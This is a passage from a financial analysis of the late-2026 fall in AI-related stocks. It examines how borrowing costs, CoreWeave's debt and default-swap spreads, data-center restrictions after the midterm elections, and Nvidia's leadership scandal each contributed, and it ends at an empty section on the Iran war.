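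The reply defends the claim that high rates hold share prices down, but it doesn't show that they caused the November fall. If investors went back to expecting 5 percent growth, the multiple would fall from 34.5 to 28.6, or 17 percent, at a discount rate of 8.5 percent. At a discount rate of 8 percent, it would fall from 41.7 to 33.3, or 20 percent. High rates therefore lower the final price without making the percentage fall any larger.

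This comparison leaves out the possibility that high rates cause the disappointment. A company that has to borrow to build data centers keeps less of its income when interest costs rise, and may have to build more slowly.

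## How did dearer borrowing hit the companies building data centers?

Higher interest rates did little direct harm to the largest cloud companies in 2026. Neoclouds were more exposed because they spend far more than they earn and must keep borrowing. In June, CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, could sell bonds at a yield below 10 percent. By early November, investors wanted more than 16 percent, and shares in CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month.

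### Who pays for a data center

The owner of a data center has to buy land, a building, power connections and chips before any customer pays for computing. Hyperscalers can pay for much of this out of their profits, but they also sell bonds. Investors lend to them at low interest rates without a claim on any particular building, because the whole company's profits back the debt.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers too, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

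A hyperscaler can also rent a data center on a long lease from a developer that borrows to build it. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the project. Its lenders rely on the rent for repayment, and the hyperscaler sometimes guarantees part of the debt as well. These leases and guarantees don't always appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts.

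Neoclouds borrow against their contracts with customers. Typically, a neocloud signs a contract to supply computing for several years, then sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and the contract and takes out a loan. The customer's payments go to the lender first, and if the neocloud fails, the lender can take the chips. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the contract is usually the better security. The neocloud sells ordinary bonds and new shares to fund whatever these loans don't cover.

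Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The investment firm Carlyle estimates these funds could provide roughly $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Carlyle advises the funds to limit their AI lending before the boom goes further, because they previously lent too much to software companies.

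### What one percentage point costs

One extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year, or 0.1% of the annual profit of a hyperscaler that makes $100 billion. Even if all $305 billion of the bonds sold in 2026 carried an extra point, the six companies would pay only about $3 billion more a year in total.

CoreWeave is much less able to absorb higher rates. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). An extra percentage point of interest on all of that debt would cost $469 million a year. Its operating income (profit before interest and tax) was $207 million in the third quarter, or about $830 million a year at that pace. Interest cost it $846 million that quarter, and it lost $709 million overall.

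CoreWeave would start paying the extra point on its debt gradually, because the interest on a fixed-rate bond stays the same until the bond matures. Higher rates hurt when a company borrows more or replaces old debt, and CoreWeave has to borrow constantly. It planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue.

CoreWeave was paying more interest by mid-2026 because it owed more, and the higher yields of the autumn had yet to affect its costs much. Its interest bill was $640 million in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026), and its debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Both had grown by 32 percent in three months, so interest stayed at an annual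 rate of about 7.2 percent of end-of-quarter debt.

Delays are expensive for the same reason. If a neocloud borrows $10 billion at 10 percent for a data center that opens six months late, it pays $500 million in interest during the delay, before any customer pays.

### From 10 percent to 7 and then to 16

Lenders had grown more confident in the first half of the year. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds from companies with weak credit ratings) to pay for a data center that CoreWeave would use. It paid 7 percent interest, down from 10 percent in November 2025, according to Stan (2026), *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. Treasury yields had risen since February, so the drop came from lenders' view of the industry.

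CoreWeave sold bonds of its own that month at a yield of 9.675 percent, and by mid-October they yielded about 15 percent, EconoTimes reported. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that on 14 October investors sold the bonds for a second straight day and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that people viewed speculative borrowing unfavorably when companies would have to refinance it "at punishingly high rates".

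The yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond passed 16 percent on 6 November, according to Owen (2026) in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*. The bond pays 9.625 percent interest, so a buyer at that yield would have paid about 77 dollars for each 100 dollars of debt.

Four days later CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, Dina reported. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails. At 16 percent, interest on $5 billion of new bonds would cost $800 million a year, nearly all of CoreWeave's operating income at its third-quarter pace.

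CoreWeave still had other ways to raise money:

| Source of money | Amount or terms | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes, which investors can swap for shares | About $4.2 billion | Raised in the third quarter |
| Loan | $2.6 billion | Closed in the third quarter |
| Loan backed by customer contracts | Yield of 7 to 7.5 percent in early talks | Planned for the following weeks |
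| Customers' prepayments and deposits | About $9 billion | Expected within three months |
| New shares | Up to 35 million | Sales program in place |

The contract-backed loan would cost about half as much as a new bond. CoreWeave expected it to get an investment-grade rating, meaning that a rating agency would consider default unlikely. Lenders thus seemed to trust CoreWeave's customers to pay, even while they doubted that CoreWeave could repay all its debts. These loans also make the bonds riskier, because each contract pledged to a secured lender leaves less for bondholders in a bankruptcy.

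CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At that rate, the $9 billion in prepayments would last little more than one quarter.

There were few reports of outright cancellations. Several companies postponed their initial public offerings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia, Phillips and Peck reported. Lenders mostly kept lending but charged more. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in the report quoted by Slashdot that investors were still comfortable financing projects further from completion but were "demanding more compensation for it".

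Shareholders suffered more. CoreWeave fell another 10 percent on 5 November, and by then its shares and Nebius's had dropped by half or more since the market's record on 6 October, according to Ya Libnan. Debt makes such losses much larger. Suppose a company's business is worth $100 billion and the company owes $60 billion, which leaves $40 billion for shareholders. If the business loses a fifth of its value, the company still owes $60 billion, so shareholders are left with $20 billion, half of what they had.

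A lower share price then makes it harder to raise money. Selling the 35 million new shares would bring in half as much as before, and buyers of convertible notes would ask for a larger stake in the company.

### What the price of default insurance implies

Investors can insure themselves against a default with a credit default swap (CDS). The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 5 November the spread on five-year swaps for CoreWeave reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, Ya Libnan reported, so insuring $100 of debt cost $12.68 a year. Owen (2026) reports in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* that Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence considers 1,000 basis points or more a general sign of distress.

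The spread implies a chance of default. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40 percent of their money, so the seller would have to pay $60 for each $100 of insured debt. A premium of $12.68 covers that loss on average if the risk of default is 12.68 / 60, or about 21 percent a year. With spread *s* and recovery rate *R*, the yearly default rate *λ* is

$$\lambda \approx \frac{s}{1-R} = \frac{0.12679}{1-0.40} \approx 0.21$$

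The risk over five years is less than five times as high, because a company that has already defaulted cannot do so again. If default can happen at any moment, the chance of at least one within five years is

$$1 - e^{-5\lambda} \approx 1 - e^{-1.06} \approx 65\%$$

This is not a forecast that CoreWeave will probably fail, because the formula treats the whole spread as default risk. Part of the spread is profit for the seller of the insurance, who wants more when many insured companies could default together in a slump. For example, when Nvidia's spread reached a record 145.45 basis points on 20 November, the same formula gave it an 11 percent chance of defaulting within five years, although it was making very large profits. Historically, well under 1 percent of companies with its AA credit rating have defaulted within five years.

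The implied risk of default also depends on the assumed recovery rate. CoreWeave has pledged many of its chips and contracts to other lenders, so its unsecured lenders might recover only 20 percent. A default would then cost the seller of the insurance more, and the same spread would imply a five-year default risk of about 55 percent. A rush of buyers can also push up the price of insurance. In mid-October investors were buying up protection on CoreWeave and Oracle, according to *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026).

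The true risk was still probably high, since the exaggeration tends to be smaller, in proportion, for weak companies than for strong ones.

CoreWeave's swap spread broke its earlier November record on 25 November, when it reached 1,314 basis points, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026). *AI债务风险骤升*, from CoreWeave Inc-A资讯, a Chinese news feed on the company's shares, cited another data company's quote of 1,534 basis points for the same day, which implies a risk of default within five years of about 72 percent. Swaps trade privately, so data companies' quotes can differ this much on a volatile day.

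Oracle's spread had reached 356 basis points the day before. The Bank of England counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, but investors saw its debt as much riskier than Nvidia's. But Robert Cohen of the bond investor DoubleLine, which had warned of an AI bubble, thought AI companies' debt was now worth buying because its prices reflected the risks, CoreWeave Inc-A资讯 reported.

### The Bank of England's warning

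The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was mainly concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others, because the financing ties so many of them together.

The Bank of England put hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. The total includes existing debt, leases, promises to buy goods and services, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is not an estimate of losses, because most of the leases will pay for computing that the companies expect to use, and many of the guarantees may never cost them anything.

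But hyperscalers are most likely to have to pay out on the guarantees when their own AI revenue falls short. If demand for AI disappoints, a neocloud may stop paying rent on a data center, and a hyperscaler that guaranteed the data center's debt would then have to pay the lenders. The Bank said the commitments could come under strain if expectations for AI revenue fell, Morningstar reported.

Financing is circular when a company invests in a business that is also its customer. A chipmaker might invest in a neocloud, for example, which might then spend the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise, but part of the demand depends on its own money. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that this makes the underlying demand hard to judge.

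The damage was still fairly contained by late November. The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets were limited and that the British financial system was resilient. Some hedge funds had made the price swings larger by cutting their borrowing, which usually means selling investments. Morningstar reported that in a worse shock, losses on shares could lead international investors to sell government bonds as well, which would raise borrowing costs further.

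### From a neocloud's loan to Nvidia's sales

When a neocloud cannot borrow, it cannot order chips, so Nvidia and AMD sell fewer unless somebody else buys them. Their shares can fall as soon as investors expect lower sales.

CoreWeave alone is too small to explain much of the fall in Nvidia's shares. It plans to invest an average of about $9.5 billion a quarter in 2026. Some of that goes to buildings and power equipment, but even if all of it went to Nvidia, it would be about 8 percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

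The loss to Nvidia would probably be smaller still. CoreWeave's revenue grew 168 percent in a year, and it had $132.5 billion of unfulfilled contracts at the end of September. If it failed to build, many of its customers would still need computing power, and hyperscalers could buy chips to provide it. Some chip orders would be delayed, though, because another company would first need a site with enough electricity. Lenders who seized CoreWeave's chips could also sell them or rent them out, competing with new ones.

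AMD's sales are much smaller than Nvidia's, so losing an order of the same size would hurt AMD more. This may help explain why AMD's shares fell much further than Nvidia's on 5 November, but neither company had reported a drop in orders from neoclouds.

A cut in spending by hyperscalers would be a much greater danger to chipmakers. Hyperscalers can still borrow, though Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, told members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros (Lagarde (2026)). She reported only small and temporary effects on similar companies.

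### General interest rates or doubts about the borrowers?

A risky bond yields as much as a safe one plus extra for the risk. On 14 October the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5.3 percent, and junk bonds yielded 8.41 percent on average, the most in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's 15 percent yield therefore breaks down into roughly 5.3 points for safe debt, 3.1 for the risk of an average junk bond and 6.6 for doubts about CoreWeave in particular.

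The split is rough, since the bonds mature at different times. But the changes over the following weeks point the same way:

| Date (2026) | Ten-year Treasury yield | CoreWeave's 2032 bond yield | CoreWeave's five-year CDS spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 October | 5.30% (brief peak) | about 15% | 1,038 |
| 5–6 November | 4.84% | above 16% | 1,267.9 |

Treasury yields fell by almost half a percentage point while CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose by about one percentage point. CoreWeave's CDS spread is even clearer evidence of doubts about the company, because it measures default risk separately from the return on safe debt.

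Rates may still have started the trouble. Early on 14 October a bad inflation report pushed up Treasury yields, and Phillips and Peck thought this might have contributed to the selling of CoreWeave's bonds, though they found the cause hard to pinpoint. Yields fell back by the end of the day, apparently because worried investors were buying safe bonds, but CoreWeave's shares had their worst day since February.

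Higher rates also make the doubts more reasonable. A neocloud that may survive a late data center if it can refinance at 8 percent could be ruined by the same delay at 12 percent. According to the Reuters report that Ya Libnan reposted, worries about neoclouds' financing had followed the late-summer rise in US rates. Some of the 6.6 points specific to CoreWeave may therefore be an indirect effect of rates.

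CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Management argued in October that signed contracts could cover the company's debts, but part of that revenue depended on CoreWeave delivering the service and having enough capacity, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). Lenders had good reason to worry about timing, because interest is due whether or not a data center is ready. In November they also had to consider new political limits on construction.

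Most of the strain therefore seems to have come from doubts about the borrowers, with higher rates making those doubts more serious. If Treasury yields had been one percentage point lower in early November and nothing else had changed, CoreWeave would still have had to pay about 15 percent on new bonds.

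## Did interest rates and oil set off the sell-off?

Rising interest rates and oil prices did not trigger the two worst days of the November sell-off. The ten-year Treasury yield fell on both days, 5 and 20 November, and Brent was cheaper on each than before the election. But high rates had probably made AI companies more vulnerable, and they are a more plausible trigger for the mid-October losses.

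### The record from 4 to 20 November

If rates and oil drove the sell-off, AI stocks should have fallen when yields or oil jumped and recovered when they dropped. The table covers all 13 trading days from 4 to 20 November. Most figures come from daily reports by the Associated Press and Xinhua, and some for 6, 11, 16 and 19 November are worked out from the next day's prices. The number in brackets after each yield is the day's change in basis points.

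| Date (November 2026) | AI stocks | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Ten-year yield | Brent, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Data center shares fell | +1.4% | +1.6% | 4.90% (−5) | 94.62 (nearly −9%) |
| 5 | Nvidia −9.3%, AMD −17.3% | −5.5% | −4.4% | 4.84% (−6) | 98.29 (+3.9%) |
| 6 | Several technology stocks rebounded | +1.1% | +0.3% | 4.86% (+2) | about 98.30 (0%) |
| 9 | Nvidia −4.3%, AMD +13.3% | +2.7% | +2.3% | 4.87% (+1) | 92.57 (−5.8%) |
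| 10 | Nvidia −5.5%, AMD more than +1% | −0.7% | −0.4% | 4.98% (+11) | 91.49 (−1.2%) |
| 11 | Nvidia +2.9% | +1.6% | +1.3% | Market closed | 92.76 (+1.4%) |
| 12 | Nvidia −4.3%, AMD +5.9% | −0.4% | −0.4% | 5.12% (+14) | 95.82 (+3.3%) |
| 13 | Nvidia −2%, AMD −8.8% | −0.9% | −0.4% | 5.14% (+2) | 95.84 (0%) |
| 16 | Nvidia fell | −2.5% | −1.9% | 5.12% (−2) | about 92.40 (−3.6%) |
| 17 | Nvidia −0.4%, AMD −0.2% | −0.7% | −1.0% | 5.10% (−2) | 93.14 (+0.8%) |
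| 18 | Nvidia −2.9%, CoreWeave −4.1% | +0.4% | −0.2% | 5.06% (−4) | 91.95 (−1.3%) |
| 19 | AMD fell sharply | −2.3% | −2.0% | 5.04% (−2) | about 92.00 (0%) |
| 20 | Nvidia −13.8%, AMD −13.3% | −5.3% | −3.7% | 4.93% (−11) | 92.57 (+0.6%) |

On 4 November, Brent crude fell to its lowest price in two months, the ten-year Treasury yield slipped, and the S&P 500 had its best day in three months, according to Associated Press' *Stock market rallies as oil prices tumble* (2026). Hospital owners and dollar stores helped lead the gains, while investors sold shares in companies tied to data centers.

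AI stocks collapsed the next day, even though oil recovered less than half of that drop and the ten-year yield fell again, from 4.90 to 4.84 percent.

The days when yields jumped are a better test. On 10 November the October inflation figure came in above forecasts, and the ten-year yield rose 11 basis points. On 12 November President Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. Brent gained 3.3 percent, and the yield rose another 14 basis points as bond traders returned from a holiday. AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026) reports that the two-year yield, which follows expectations for the Federal Reserve, rose by a similar amount. The index of semiconductor shares lost only 0.5 percent that day, even though oil prices and yields both rose, which is how the war was supposed to hurt AI stocks.

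Between the close on 9 November and the close on 12 November, the ten-year yield rose by 25 basis points and the Composite gained 0.4 percent. If US shares have a duration of about 20 years, as Gormsen and Lazarus estimated, that rise in the yield should have lowered their prices by about 5 percent. Nvidia was also facing a scandal that week, which should have lowered prices further.

News from the Federal Reserve had just as little effect on 18 November. The Composite rose 0.4 percent that day, when the Fed released its October minutes and Waller called for a half-point increase, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

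Over these days, the correlation between daily changes in the yield and in the Composite was about +0.5, on a scale from −1 (always moving in opposite directions) to +1 (always moving in the same direction). If rising yields were driving AI stocks down, it should be clearly negative. Without 5 and 20 November it was about +0.15, which is close to zero for so few days. The Composite gained 3.4 percent while the yield rose from 4.84 to 5.14 percent, then lost 10 percent in a week while the yield fell back to 4.93 percent.

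Oil had a clearer effect on the broad market. The S&P 500 rose strongly on 4 and 9 November, when Brent fell most, and the Associated Press credited cheaper oil for much of the second gain. But oil cannot explain the worst losses in AI stocks. Brent fell 3.6 percent on 16 November, when the Composite lost 2.5 percent, and hardly moved on 19 and 20 November.

### What falling yields can hide

The fall in yields on the worst days does not rule out interest rates as a cause of the sell-off. The drop in AI stocks may itself have pushed yields down by leading investors to buy bonds for safety.

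The ten-year yield climbed toward 5.15 percent on the morning of 17 November, helped by strong retail spending, then fell to 5.10 percent after sharp drops in AI stocks sent investors toward safer assets, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026). A table of closing prices shows only the day's small fall in the yield, not the morning's rise.

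Something similar could have happened on 5 or 20 November, but yields would have had to rise very sharply during the day to matter. If shares have a duration of 20 years, even a jump of 10 basis points would lower their prices by about 2 percent, and the Composite lost more than 5 percent on each day. Removing the effect of the flight to safety from the figures would probably turn a fall in yields into a small change, but it would not produce a sharp rise.

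For neoclouds, money still became more expensive in early November, because lenders' doubts about the borrowers outweighed the fall in Treasury yields.

A trigger starts a fall and so explains its timing, while a vulnerability makes the fall larger once something else has started it. Daily prices are good evidence about triggers but poor evidence about vulnerabilities, which may exist for months without doing visible damage.

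Suppose a data center earns 12 percent a year on what it cost to build, and new restrictions reduce that to 10 percent. An owner who borrowed at 8 percent still makes a profit, though its margin falls from 4 points to 2. An owner who borrowed at 11 percent goes from a 1-point profit to a 1-point loss. The restrictions are the trigger in both cases, but only the second owner is in danger of failing. On 5 November, the Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan described a similar risk to smaller companies, because higher rates had already limited their ability to raise money before the election.

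The case that rates triggered the sell-off is stronger for 14 October, when yields briefly jumped and CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell heavily. Nearly half of the Composite's eventual loss came before the election, so an explanation that begins on 4 November leaves out much of the fall. But even in October, the yield was falling during most of the decline in AI stocks.

### The midterm elections and limits on data centers

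Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships on 3 November. The governorships mattered more to AI companies because a data center needs local permits, land, water and a grid connection. The Associated Press reported that voters of both parties were wary of AI and blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. Some winning candidates wanted to slow or pause construction.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses put at risk around 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected to be added in 2028. In the report reposted by Ya Libnan, Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management pointed out that many planned sites still needed permits. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, considered a slower buildout the election's main lasting consequence for the market.

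The timing is the best evidence for this explanation. Data center shares fell on the first trading day after the vote, while most of the market rose. Worry about the whole economy would not have produced that split.

The size of the fall is harder to explain. The semiconductor index lost 12 percent on 5 November, which is reasonable if investors expect chipmakers to lose 12 percent of their future profits. That would happen if new US data centers would have provided 40 percent of those profits and restrictions permanently canceled 30 percent of the data centers. But if the restrictions delayed the same projects by only a year, the loss would be less than 1 percent at a discount rate of 8 percent. The UBS estimate describes capacity at risk in a single year, so it gives limited support for a 12 percent loss.

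Investors soon seemed less worried. On 9 November AMD rose 13.3 percent and recovered everything it had lost the week before, according to the Associated Press. Constellation Energy, which supplies power to data centers, gained 10.5 percent after reporting good results. The election result had not changed in the previous four days, so part of the first reaction was probably panic.

The election is also less convincing as the trigger for the 20 November sell-off. Troise and Veiga include the winning candidates' plans among the reasons for that day's losses, but they say the plans had worsened an existing fear of a bubble.

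### Doubts about AI profits and high share prices

Investors had worried for months that AI would never earn enough to justify its cost, which helps explain why good news from Nvidia did little to lift shares in November. On 17 November, after trading had closed, the company reported revenue well above forecasts and predicted 130 billion dollars for the following quarter, compared with the roughly 125 billion analysts had expected. The next day its shares rose 2.7 percent at first but finished 2.9 percent lower, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026).

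Record chip sales show that Nvidia's customers are still spending on AI, but not that the spending pays off. An investor who doubts those customers' future profits can see very high chip sales as a sign of how far the industry could fall.

Morningstar reported that Anthropic's filing for its share sale listed spending commitments of 900.9 billion dollars, with around half due within five years. That half comes to about 90 billion dollars a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought Anthropic needed much faster revenue growth over the next two years to justify its valuation. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1 percent on 20 November, their second day of trading.

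Smaller companies had similar trouble. Nebius shares fell 16.8 percent on 12 November after its quarterly report, although revenue had risen sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The next day Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reported record revenue but a lower profit margin and a disappointing outlook, and its shares fell 6.2 percent.

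The main problem with this explanation is that little new evidence of weak demand appeared in November. Christopher Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, said investors feared that AI spending had peaked despite "a lack of any compelling evidence as yet". A change of mood may still have been enough to set off the sell-off, since much of an AI company's value depends on future profits.

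High prices made such a change more dangerous. Nvidia's shares had risen 1,722 percent in the four years before their October record, compared with about 109 percent for the S&P 500, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026). Investors with gains that large could sell after a large fall and still keep most of them.

By 12 November, though, Nvidia was trading at only 12 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2012, AsiaOne reported. The following week it fell 13.8 percent in one day. Shares at that valuation can still be overpriced if the earnings forecasts are too high, so this second fall makes more sense as a loss of confidence in Nvidia's future profits. High share prices, like high interest rates, made the market vulnerable, but both had lasted too long to explain why investors sold on a particular day.

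### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

Nvidia's shares fell 4.3 percent on 9 November after the company announced an inquiry into the relationship between Jensen Huang, its chief executive and co-founder, and a business executive. The New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded that the business executive was gathering information for China. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets, and China's foreign ministry called the allegations smears, the Associated Press reported.

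Nvidia's shares fell another 5.5 percent on 10 November, bringing the two-day loss in market value to about 430 billion dollars (정, 2026). Inflation was also above forecasts that day, and *뉴욕증시, 물가 우려에 일제히 하락⋯나스닥 0.74% ↓* (정, 2026) attributes the selling of technology stocks to both the scandal and fear of higher rates. But Broadcom, a rival chip designer, rose nearly 4 percent and AMD more than 1 percent (中新经纬, *美股收盘*, 2026). Higher rates would have hurt them too, so most of Nvidia's loss that day came from the scandal.

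Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14 percent at the opening but finished 4.3 percent lower, while AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5 percent. Investors seemed to expect other companies to win some of Nvidia's business. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that customers would switch if rivals' chips became better, and that demand was not falling.

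The more serious concern was Nvidia's large-scale circular financing, in which it invested in its customers and guaranteed their debts. Thomas Hayes, chairman of Great Hill Capital, expected the practice to end with Huang's resignation, which he called a "short-term death blow to the industry", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). If Hayes was right, neoclouds would have to borrow without Nvidia's help, and the most speculative part of the demand for chips might disappear. Wood thought this fear was driving the selling on 20 November.

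The recovery supports this view, because it began on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang. Choe (2026) reports in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that part of that surge disappeared the next day, while much of the rest of the market rose. Huang's return evidently settled only some of investors' worries.

The affair cannot explain 5 November, because Nvidia's shares reacted to it only the following week. It also explains 20 November less well than 12 November. AMD and Broadcom gained from Nvidia's trouble on 12 November, the day of the resignation, but fell 13.3 and 12.1 percent on 20 November, so investors were no longer just moving money from one chipmaker to another.

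### Which companies fell most?

Each explanation implies a different pattern of losses among hyperscalers, chipmakers and neoclouds. The first four rows of this table give the rough pattern expected under each explanation, and the last three give the actual changes.

| | Hyperscalers | Chipmakers | Neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Moderate fall | Moderate fall | Largest fall |
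| Limits on new data centers | Small change | Large fall | Large fall |
| Doubts about returns on AI | Large fall | Large fall | Large fall |
| Huang's departure | Small change | Nvidia falls, rivals gain | Large fall if Nvidia stops financing them |
| Actual, 4 November | Microsoft and Amazon up more than 5% | Nvidia and Micron under pressure | – |
| Actual, 5 November | Amazon and Alphabet −2.2% | Nvidia −9.3%, AMD −17.3% | CoreWeave −9.8%, Nebius −15% |
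| Actual, 12 November | – | Nvidia −4.3%, AMD +5.9%, Broadcom +5.5% | CoreWeave −6.9%, Nebius −16.8% |

Limits on data centers best fit the stock moves of 4 and 5 November. Such limits directly reduce orders for chips. Hyperscalers would grow more slowly, but they would also spend less, and their existing data centers might become more valuable. If investors had mainly worried about poor returns on AI, hyperscalers' shares should have fallen more, because those companies spend the most on it.

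Borrowing costs don't explain the falls on those two days well. Nvidia earns far more than it needs for investment, yet its shares fell almost as much on 5 November as those of heavily indebted CoreWeave, and AMD's fell more than either neocloud's. But CoreWeave's shares had already fallen a long way in October, so investors may have priced in much of its weakness before the election.

The possible effect of debt is clearer in the losses since 6 October. By 5 November the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half of their value, while Nvidia, despite the scandal, was down 27 percent by 11 November. Expensive borrowing could explain why the neoclouds fell further, but so could their smaller number of customers, greater risk of delay and dependence on Nvidia's support.

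On 12 November the two neoclouds fell while Nvidia's rivals rose. The jump in yields and the threat to Nvidia's financing could each have caused this, and Nebius had also published its results, so that day's price moves don't show which mattered more.

The losses on 20 November were broader. Bloom Energy, which provides power for data centers, fell 15.3 percent and Corning, which makes optical products for them, fell 10.9 percent, Troise and Veiga reported. But the homebuilder Lennar gained 1 percent. Homebuilders are among the companies most exposed to interest rates, so a scare about rates should have hurt Lennar too, but investors were selling shares in companies tied to the AI buildout in particular.

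### How analysts divided the blame

The Associated Press described a "rolling chain of worries" in which investors first feared that AI stocks had become too expensive, then that high interest rates would leave less borrowed money for growth, and finally that Democrats would restrict data centers. By this account, the worry about rates came before the November trigger and added to the effect of high stock prices.

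On 20 November, Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB, cited high financing costs, excessive AI spending and possible US legislation together, according to Morningstar. Wood put more weight on Nvidia's role as a lender. Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at the investment firm Baird, told Troise and Veiga that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend unlimited amounts and support the whole stock market.

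None of these analysts estimated how many percentage points of the fall each cause accounted for. Expensive loans, local restrictions, weak profits and the loss of Nvidia's backing would each lead companies to build fewer data centers and order fewer chips, so a fall in chipmakers' shares cannot by itself show which one worried investors.

Oil was mostly absent from these explanations of the AI losses. Analysts who mentioned financing costs meant the cost of borrowing, which the war had helped raise months earlier by adding to inflation. On 1 December AI stocks and the rest of the market diverged again, but this time AI stocks did better. They rose while signs of a stronger economy revived worries about higher rates and held back other shares, according to Choe (2026), in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*.

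## Would a quick end to the Iran war rescue the market?

Peace with Iran would probably make oil cheaper and lift the stock market, at least for a while. It would be less likely to rescue AI stocks, which fell within days of the June peace deal and again in November as oil got cheaper.

### What Katie Martin and Andrew Bailey said

According to a second-hand account, Katie Martin, a columnist at the Financial Times, thinks a quick end to the war could rescue the market, but the account doesn't include Martin's reasoning. But Martin also wrote in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* (Martin, 2026), which the broadcaster CNA republished on 7 November, that any reasonable person could see the "hallmarks of an unsustainable party" in the market.

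Martin had already linked the war to share prices in a column that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic on 5 July, when the June deal still held. The column said that the gradual fading of the war had lowered oil prices and eased the pressure on central banks to raise interest rates. Martin saw this as a reason not to expect an imminent crash, because a sharp rise in interest rates is the most likely thing to burst a bubble.

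Martin did not think low interest rates would solve the AI industry's own problems. Large companies were objecting to the cost of AI and switching to cheaper models, and investors were no longer convinced that AI spending would turn into revenue. Microsoft's shares had lost about 20 percent since the start of the year. Martin also cited the broker Panmure Liberum, which had adjusted share valuations for inflated profit forecasts and found a bubble far larger than any in US history. On this view, peace would remove one thing that could burst the bubble, but the shares would still be overpriced.

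Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 5 November that resolving the conflict was the best thing that could happen. The Bank expected its next moves on interest rates to depend largely on the war, so his comment supports the idea that peace would bring lower rates, at least in Britain. The remark was not a forecast for AI stocks, which had one of their worst days of the year that day.

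For peace to rescue the market through interest rates, five steps have to follow in turn: oil prices fall, inflation eases, the Federal Reserve stops raising rates, long-term yields fall, and investors respond by buying AI stocks. In June, many investors bet that reopening the Strait of Hormuz would ease inflation and make lower interest rates more likely, according to The Irish Times' *Oil prices retreat as the US and Iran reach peace agreement* (2026). But even if each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be only about a third.

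### How shares reacted to war and peace in 2026

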